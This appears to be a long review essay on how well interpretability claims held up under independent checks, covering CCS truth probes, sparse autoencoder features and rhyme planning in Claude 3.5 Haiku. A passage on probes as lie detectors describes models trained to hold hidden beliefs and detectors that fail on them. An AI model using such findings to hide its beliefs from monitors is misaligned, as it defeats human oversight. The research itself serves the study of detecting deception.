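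Emmons made a simpler point in May, five months after Burns and colleagues' paper, using numbers they had already published. They had compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied PCA to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question. PCA doesn't use consistency or probability, yet its average accuracy was 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 for CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy apparently came from the pairing of texts. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels most of what they have in common, and whether the text is true is one of the few things left.

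Levinstein and Herrmann published their check in July 2023, seven months after the CCS paper. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the pair found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth. For example, a feature for "most people believe this" would also tend to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

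In August, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* identified another weakness. All the original experiments used datasets with equal numbers of each answer, and CCS could fail when the numbers were unequal. This is awkward for a method that needs no labels, because balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers.

### Why any feature will do

Farquhar and colleagues published the most thorough check in December 2023, twelve months after the claim. It begins with a proof short enough to give in full. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its two loss terms are

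consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible, and the probe's output for each question is h. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so the output is "no". "Is Paris in France?" has four, so the output is "yes". This probe only counts words, but a probe for truth could not achieve a lower loss.

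Real probes output values between 0 and 1 rather than exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for that case. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 for a question, subtracting each value from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.9, which reverses the answer without changing the loss. Doing this for selected questions can produce any desired set of answers. When the two values do not add up to 1, however, the subtraction can change the original loss. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The theorem therefore uses a symmetrical version of the loss, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a correction.

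Both theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can only use what the activations contain, and a language model may have no direction that clearly encodes whether the number of words is even. What CCS learns in practice depends on which suitable features are prominent in the activations, and the theorems give no reason to expect truth to be the most prominent.

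### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns in practice on Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and two smaller models, one of which Burns and colleagues had also used. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and a clustering method all scored highly, in line with the original results.

Next they added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. PCA and the clustering method sorted the prompts by the random word instead. They ran CCS 50 times, changing only the probe's random starting values. The results were mixed, but in a substantial number of runs CCS sorted the prompts by the random word with 100 per cent accuracy.

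Both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both a probability of 1, for a loss of 2. To get a low loss, the probe has to favor the text labelled "positive" when the pair ends in one word and the text labelled "negative" when it ends in the other, which means combining the word with the label. The black-and-white linear probes in Othello failed because they could not make this kind of combination. A linear probe can read the combination only if the activations already contain it as a direction. Chinchilla's activations seem to have done so, though it is hard to see what use the model would have for the combination.

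A second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. The prompt does encourage this result, since it describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probe might not represent her opinion, but only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the label at the end.

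A subtler version of the prompt left out Alice's opinion and showed her classifying texts by topic, deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted the answer Alice would give about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and the clustering method mostly gave the correct answers here, so the distracting feature was not always the most prominent one.

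Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the information was in the activations, but training with the CCS loss did not reliably find it. Burns had anticipated part of this problem in a December 2022 essay, arguing that a model would have only a few truth-like features and that researchers could go through them to find the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Their experiments did not count these features, so the disagreement remains open.

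Researchers have continued to develop the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from much the same problem that Farquhar and colleagues identified. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. In November 2025, almost three years after the original paper, Schouten and Bloem (2025) reformulated CCS as a problem with an exact solution, so a computer can calculate the direction without searching from a random start. The new version performed about as well as CCS.

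### Why the two claims fared differently

A short program can compute the true Othello board after any sequence of moves, and researchers can edit the network's representation of the board to see whether the predicted moves change accordingly. Once they had done that, the existence of the representation was fairly secure, but its format was still in doubt. Nanda's recheck simplified the claim without changing the main result.

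The CCS datasets record the correct answers about the world, which can differ from what a model takes to be true. On ordinary questions, a feature for truth and a feature for what a well-informed person would say give nearly identical answers, so neither higher accuracy nor a rerun could distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues had to construct cases in which the possible explanations made different predictions.

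A likely reason this took twelve months is that "this might not be truth" is too vague to test until somebody proposes what else the probe could have found. For Othello, the alternative was specific from the beginning, since many researchers already suspected that networks represent features linearly. Computing power does not explain the delay, because the first theorem needs two lines of algebra, Emmons's comparison needed only the published numbers, and the experiments also worked on a model that the original team had used.

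### Probes as lie detectors

Burns and colleagues suggested trying CCS on models that lie, once someone had built a suitable test. Researchers have since built such tests for other probes, including some trained on labelled examples. These tests show whether training on labels makes a probe work on models that lie, but they don't check CCS itself.

One difficulty is finding a model that demonstrably believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and confirmed those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors Cooney tested worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities became much less accurate. Only the detector that read the written reasoning remained strong,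 scoring 0.82 where guessing would score 0.5. The comparison somewhat favours that detector, because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

A probe can also learn the wrong thing if the text reveals the label. For example, if every false statement in the training data comes from a model told to play a liar, the probe may learn to recognise that instruction instead of falsehood. BlackboxNLP, the workshop where the Othello recheck appeared, listed this kind of leakage among the concerns behind its 2026 reproducibility challenge.

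*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character, so that recognising the character didn't help to tell them apart. Huben had raised role-play as a problem for CCS in December 2022, 45 months earlier.

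## Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's activations into thousands of features, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents, whereas a probe looks for a property they have already chosen. Two teams published influential results with SAEs in September and October 2023, and within weeks someone outside both teams had the method working. It was early 2025 before anyone thoroughly tested whether a second run finds the same features, whether an untrained network yields equally convincing ones, and whether the features beat simpler tools at practical tasks, and most of the results were disappointing.

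### Splitting activations into features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis explains such mixtures by supposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction, and the overlaps between directions cause little interference when few features are active at once.

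An SAE tries to recover those directions. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activations it reads. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. It turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths c, and then rebuilds x from them:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_n f_n

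ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and the directions f are the rows of the matrix M. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c_1| + |c_2| + … + |c_n|)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by α, which pushes most of the strengths to 0.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), α is 0.1, and the dictionary contains f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (0, 1) and f_3 = (0.6, 0.8).

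| Description of (3, 4) | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of f_1 and 4 of f_2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 of f_3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 of f_2 | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |

The first two descriptions are both exact, but the one that uses a single feature has a lower penalty. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. In both designs, the loss doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the model uses it, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

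### What the first papers claimed

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small Pythia models. An SAE learns too many features for anyone to read through, so they used automated interpretability scoring. A language model reads passages where a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, then uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one supposedly for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

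On average, the features scored higher than neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last one. The team also returned to the indirect object identification task, where they could change which name the model predicted by patching fewer SAE features than PCA components, so the features had some connection to the model's behavior.

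Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a much simpler model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, but focused on one with 4,096. For selected features, they argued that each responds to a specific context, affects the output in a way that fits that context, matches no single neuron, and also appears in a second model.

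"Towards Monosemanticity" describes a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. In a second transformer, trained from a different random seed, the researchers found a feature whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91. They said they had picked such features because they were easy to analyse. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features, though they thought the matches across models suggested so.

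In May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. According to the abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the features work across languages, respond to images although the SAEs saw only text, and can steer the model. The best-known one steered it towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet's parameters, so outsiders can apply the recipe to other models but cannot rerun it on this one. (The paper reached a preprint server only in May 2026. Measured from that date, nearly every check in this section would have a negative lag.)

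### Confirmation within weeks

The two 2023 papers partly confirmed each other. A member of Cunningham's team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams had followed an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others, and called the coincidence "a form of replication". Neither team had set out to check the other, but they studied different parts of different models, one the residual stream and the other an MLP, so their agreement is more informative than a rerun would have been. Bricken and colleagues said that the results on deeper models made them more confident in their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* can't count as a further independent check, because Hoagy Cunningham is also one of its authors.

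Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* appeared in October 2023, the same month as Anthropic's paper. It tested the paper's central claim, that the method extracts interpretable features from a one-layer model, and included training code and several trained SAEs so that others could inspect the result.

Bricken and colleagues had found that in very wide SAEs most features hardly ever fire and have no obvious meaning. In a later note on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic credited Nanda with noticing in the replication that nearly all of these features point in the same direction. Different random seeds also produced the same direction, which a comment under his post calls "by far the weirdest result." It was the first thing outsiders found to be stable across seeds, although nobody could interpret it.

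Ready-made SAEs for larger models followed. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* came out of a training programme in the winter of 2023–24, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, in August 2024. These collections showed that the recipe works in many layers of a normal language model, but they did not test whether another run would produce the same dictionary. Gemma Scope could not have been used to test this, because DeepMind's team started every SAE in it from the same random seed.

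### A different dictionary every time

SAE training starts from random values. If the features an SAE finds are properties of the model, those values should have little effect on them, and the first results supported this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported in May 2024 that its training runs were robust across two seeds. In early comparisons on GPT-2, SAEs trained with different seeds shared more than 90 per cent of their features.

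The first large study, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), came out in January 2025, fifteen months after Anthropic's paper. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. Because features have no natural order, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with one in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

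The researchers paired the features of two SAEs twice, once by their encoder weights, which determine when a feature switches on, and once by their decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared 42 per cent of them. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

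Some of the unshared features were meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the features and scored how well each description separated text that activates the feature from text that does not. They selected the example pairs below to show the contrast.

| Similarity | Feature in the first SAE (score) | Partner in the second SAE (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |
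| 0.75 | Percent signs (0.95) | Percent signs (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

The citation feature looks good, but the second run did not find it. This can happen, for example, when a dictionary has room for one more entry and two candidates would reduce the loss by the same amount. The SAE then learns whichever candidate is closer to its random starting point. More runs help only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other SAEs.

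The earlier figure of 90 per cent came from smaller SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in that kind, so the figure was not a mistake. TopK SAEs overlapped less, even at the same sparsity, and so did larger SAEs. The study did not refute Bricken and colleagues' match between two Arabic features, which showed that one carefully chosen feature recurs. But it did undermine the hope that an SAE could list all of a model's concepts, since two equally good lists may share fewer than half their entries.

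In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a milder interpretation of this instability. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable features. The unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. They also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions differed.

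A sparse autoencoder can be useful for reconstructing activations even if its individual features can't be relied on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) makes this distinction in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Also in January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a control test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random parameters. They randomized all the parameters in some versions and kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) in others. They also used Pythia's own snapshots from before training.

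The study scored 100 features per SAE using fuzzing, in which a language model receives a description of a feature and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped at the largest model size, but the random networks scored lower at the smallest.

Another of their controls helps explain why. When they gave the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word looked unrelated, scores fell to about chance. By contrast, a network with fixed random parameters still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. "Fires on this word" is about the easiest description to write and score.

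Soon after Heap and colleagues' paper appeared, critics accepted the result but blamed the scoring pipeline, which scores a feature for one word as highly as a feature for an abstract idea. The team's own data support the critics. In trained models, features were active across a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Korznikov and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which sounds like a criticism of SAEs, whereas the later title is a criticism of the metrics.

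Bricken and colleagues had already used this kind of control in 2023, when they compared their one-layer model with a random version. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, the automated scores differed between the two. The discovery that this result doesn't carry over to larger models came fifteen months later.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a demonstration in which a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Most such correlations would vanish after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Heap and colleagues' scores are a harder case because they are well above chance but no better than those from a random network, and that kind of correction does not remove such results. The paper recommends comparing against several altered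 networks, such as partly trained ones or ones with a single block randomised, because each rules out a different explanation.

### How reliable are the scores?

If automated scores can't distinguish a trained network from a random one, it is worth asking how well they measure anything. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their measure of reliability is

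ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between features. If those differences have a variance of 1 and rescoring the same feature adds a variance of 3, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. Values below 0.5 are treated as poor. The figures below are for Pythia-160M. Cunningham and colleagues used the simulation score. In detection, a language model predicts which whole passages activate the feature.

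| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Random choice of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Some of the variation in the last row may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia. This doesn't explain the variation from the random choice of passages. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing did badly throughout, and even rewording the description changed the results. These choices affected all the scores more than the type of SAE did.

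Average scores were much steadier, with mean detection scores ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. This partly protects Heap and colleagues' comparison, and Cunningham and colleagues' earlier one, because both rely on averages over many features. The variation in individual features' scores is a bigger problem for anyone who uses a high score to judge that a particular feature is real.

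### Features against simpler tools

A feature could be unstable and badly scored and still be useful. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had suggested that a good decomposition would let researchers monitor a model for particular features, and probing is a natural way to test that. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues) reported such a test in February 2025, sixteen months after Anthropic's paper.

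*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes trained on raw activations under difficult conditions. There was good reason to expect the features to help. When labelled data are poor, a probe on thousands of raw activations can easily fit a coincidence, and concept-like features should give it fewer chances to do so. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but combining them with ordinary methods did not consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. SAEs also seemed good at finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but the researchers then found simple methods that did about as well.

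In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the training data did not cover. Linear probes on the activations did better than SAEs and needed little compute. The team said that, partly because of this result, it would give basic SAE research lower priority for now.

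The two negative results are less independent of each other than they appear, because the papers share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. The DeepMind report also shares an author, Callum McDougall, with the Claude paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so it is an independent check of the two 2023 papers but not of that one. However, several of the DeepMind report's authors had built SAEs themselves and had little reason to want a negative result.

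The debate that followed was mostly about what the probing test had measured. One critic pointed out that even a perfect dictionary of concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few concepts, not how good the dictionary was. A fairer test would let a person use their understanding of the features, for example to exclude those that should be irrelevant.

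The critic's example was a classifier that has picked up a spurious connection with gender. A researcher can switch off the features that seem to be about gender without needing data that separate gender from the property of interest. But the critic conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing result was only part of the evidence. Other practical tests had also failed, the dictionaries had known defects such as missing features, and the few successes seemed contrived. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than linear probes, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concept. I think both points are correct.

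A dictionary must contain the concept of harmful intent to do well at this task, but containing it doesn't guarantee good results. By the end, people on both sides were comparing SAEs to clustering methods, which are useful for suggesting hypotheses but don't reveal a model's true components.

### Steering with the right features

Later evidence on SAEs was more favourable for steering, the use that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had demonstrated most vividly. A benchmark had found that simple methods, including prompting, steered models better than SAE features did, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025) traces most of that gap to the choice of features. Researchers usually picked a feature by its description, which summarises the text that activates it, but a feature that activates on text about cake may not make the model write about cake. Choosing features by their effect on the output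 closed most of the gap.

Finding the right features remains laborious. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. One reason is that a dictionary may split a concept among several similar features, and choosing only the top-scoring ones then misses some of them.

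Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how much steering a feature would need from the SAE's weights alone. How closely neighbouring features crowd around it partly predicted this, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. On one of the models, crowding predicted only whether a feature could steer at all, and the signal weakened in deep layers. The original claim that features can steer a model has therefore held up, but a feature's label is a poor guide to whether that feature will.

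### Why existence was easier to check than usefulness

To confirm that SAEs produce interpretable features, Nanda needed one small model, one trained SAE and some time to read the passages that activated its features. Success in such a test is easy to recognise, and Anthropic had published advice on training SAEs. The test is also lenient, because a few convincing features are enough to pass it.

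Testing stability requires at least two SAEs that differ only in their seed and a method for pairing their features. Researchers also need a reason to doubt that the features are stable, and the early figure of 90 per cent overlap had removed much of that doubt. That figure no longer applied once researchers moved to larger dictionaries and TopK designs, though nobody had shown it to be wrong. There was also little obvious reason to repeat the random-network control, because the one-layer model had passed it in the original paper. Training large dictionaries is also expensive, but Heap and colleagues needed only open models and modest amounts of data to find the problem.

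Usefulness was harder to test because the 2023 papers described practical uses mainly as prospects. Outsiders had to choose a task, define success and find the strongest competing method, and that last step took the most persistence. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team say promising results repeatedly "tricked" them, until they tried hard to find a better baseline and the SAEs' advantage disappeared. They had published a more favourable post a few months before the paper. Counting that post as the test would shorten the lag by several months and record the wrong result.

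## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The sparse autoencoder papers described a general method that outsiders could try on any open model. In March 2025 Anthropic made a claim about one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose parameters it has not released. It claimed that Haiku picks a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with that word. Five months later, the first independent team to look for this in an open model reported that it had found no sign of it. Later teams found parts of it in a few models, but nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the experiment on Haiku.

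### The claim

The claim comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one of two papers Anthropic announced together. Lindsey and colleagues distinguished two ways a model could finish a rhyming couplet. It could improvise, writing the second line without regard to its ending and finding a rhyme only at the last word. Or it could plan, choosing a candidate word first and writing the line to lead up to it.

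Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led Haiku to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, which changed the middle of the line as well as its ending.

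The strongest evidence came from intervening at one token position at a time. The team suppressed both features and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the line's last word only when done at the newline. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a planned word made Haiku end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed features in the other poems or the model does not always plan. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that they also gave no figures for how strongly they steered the model.

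### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The second paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how the team found these features. An SAE shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how one feature gives rise to the next, because the MLPs in between transform them in complicated ways. A transcoder gets around this by reading an MLP's input and predicting its output from a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

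a_L = JumpReLU(E_L x_L)

ŷ_L = D_(1→L) a_1 + D_(2→L) a_2 + … + D_(L→L) a_L

Here x_L is the residual stream at layer L, a_L lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_L is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0. The training loss has the same two parts as a simple SAE's. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features.

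Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a "replacement model" that is easier to study, but it is not very accurate. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a set of fairly difficult prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The output then matches the original exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a multiplication:

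effect of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The total input to feature t is the sum of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "rabbit" feature on the newline has a threshold of 1.5 and receives three inputs.

| Source | Strength | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for the sound "-abbit" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature for "carrot" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Transcoder error | | | −0.2 |

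The total is 3.0, so the feature is active. Without "carrot" the total would be 1.8 and the feature would stay active, but without the sound it would be 1.0 and the feature would switch off.

An attribution graph is a map of all such effects on one prompt, from the input tokens to the output. It can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the unimportant ones. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" in the output and traced its causes back to the newline.

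The graph cannot show why Haiku attends to one token rather than another, because the attention patterns are held fixed. The corrected replacement model may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from Haiku's. The steering experiments matter more than the graph because they intervened on Haiku itself.

### Open tools and a known circuit

Along with the paper, Ameisen and colleagues published the code for their graph viewer and advice on training CLTs. Other tools followed in 2025: an open library called circuit-tracer, single-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and public CLTs for the small models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs for the two smallest Qwen3 models came out in 2026.

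The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method itself in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The post is undated, so its lag is unknown. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and tried it on a task that other researchers had already analysed. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model must continue with a number greater than 11. A 2023 study had traced this ability to particular MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

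The match with the earlier study was partial. Several influential features favoured large numbers, but the top one favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another was active only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. Some features had no counterpart in the earlier study, including one that favoured even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases such as "pros and cons".

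Goodfire concluded that CLTs find relevant structure without the original study's laborious experiments, though the results are less clean. The team selected features from a single prompt, and using many prompts might have brought the two accounts closer together. The result offers some reassurance that the method works outside Anthropic, but it is not evidence for or against Haiku planning its rhymes.

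### Looking for plans in open models

The first independent check of the rhyme claim, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues), appeared in August 2025. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no circuit that met both of their criteria for planning, and suppressing the features for "habit" did not change the earlier words of the line. They took this as a sign that the model was improvising, but they tested only one poetry prompt, on a model that is probably far smaller than Haiku.

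Maar, Paperno and colleagues published a much broader study, *What's the Plan?*, in January 2026. It covered 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and did not use transcoders. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines from each family and subtracted one average from the other. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token of a new first line. On Manifund, where they raised the money, they put the computing cost at $600 to $800.

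When steered on the last word of the first line, nearly all the models ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. This doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation, because changing the activations on "wing" to resemble those of "night" is much like editing the poem. A model that attended to that word only when choosing the rhyme would respond the same way.

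Maar and colleagues also tested planning more directly. They gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its final word, and had it supply that word. If the line had been written to lead up to its rhyme, the model should often choose a word from the right rhyme family, even with no indication that the line came from a poem. Every model did so more often than chance, and the results for steered lines were about as good as for normal ones. In one example, steering changed Gemma 2 9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

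Steering at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026), Hanna and Ameisen were more sceptical of planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. The largest model met this standard on a simple task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

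In couplets, the larger models showed little sign of planning for most of the second line. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the first line, where the model retrieved the sound to match. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the earlier words in the second line did not prepare for the new rhyme. With the last word removed, the steered model was as likely to produce that rhyme after a line written without steering as after one written with it.

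The two studies disagree about whether the middle of a line adapts to its ending, even though Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. This may be because Maar and colleagues used the average difference between two sets of lines, which includes more than sound. For example, lines that end in "night" may share topics as well as a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen moved only features for vowels and consonants.

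Neither study is independent under the rule used here. Emmanuel Ameisen and Callum McDougall co-wrote both Anthropic papers, and McDougall also worked on the study by Maar and colleagues. Ameisen's involvement in both Anthropic papers does not seem to have helped the original claim much.

### A newline that matters in one model

In May 2026, Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families in *Where's the Plan?*, which shares no author with the original study. They tested separately whether the newline contains information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses that information.

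Probes could read the rhyme from activations at the newline in the largest model of every family. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They patched activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the poem then rhymed with "fear". The figures below are for patching all layers at one position.

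| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, and patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. The other 13 models took the rhyme from the last word throughout, even when probes could also read it at the newline. Probes alone would have suggested a plan at the newline in all three families.

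This is the best independent support for the claim so far, since it shows that a language model can represent a rhyme at the newline and use that representation later. The experiment covered only five pairs of lines, but a second method, steering, gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family. The experiment does not show that Gemma 3 27B represents a particular word at the newline, because the patch transfers a rhyme and any rhyming word counts as a success.

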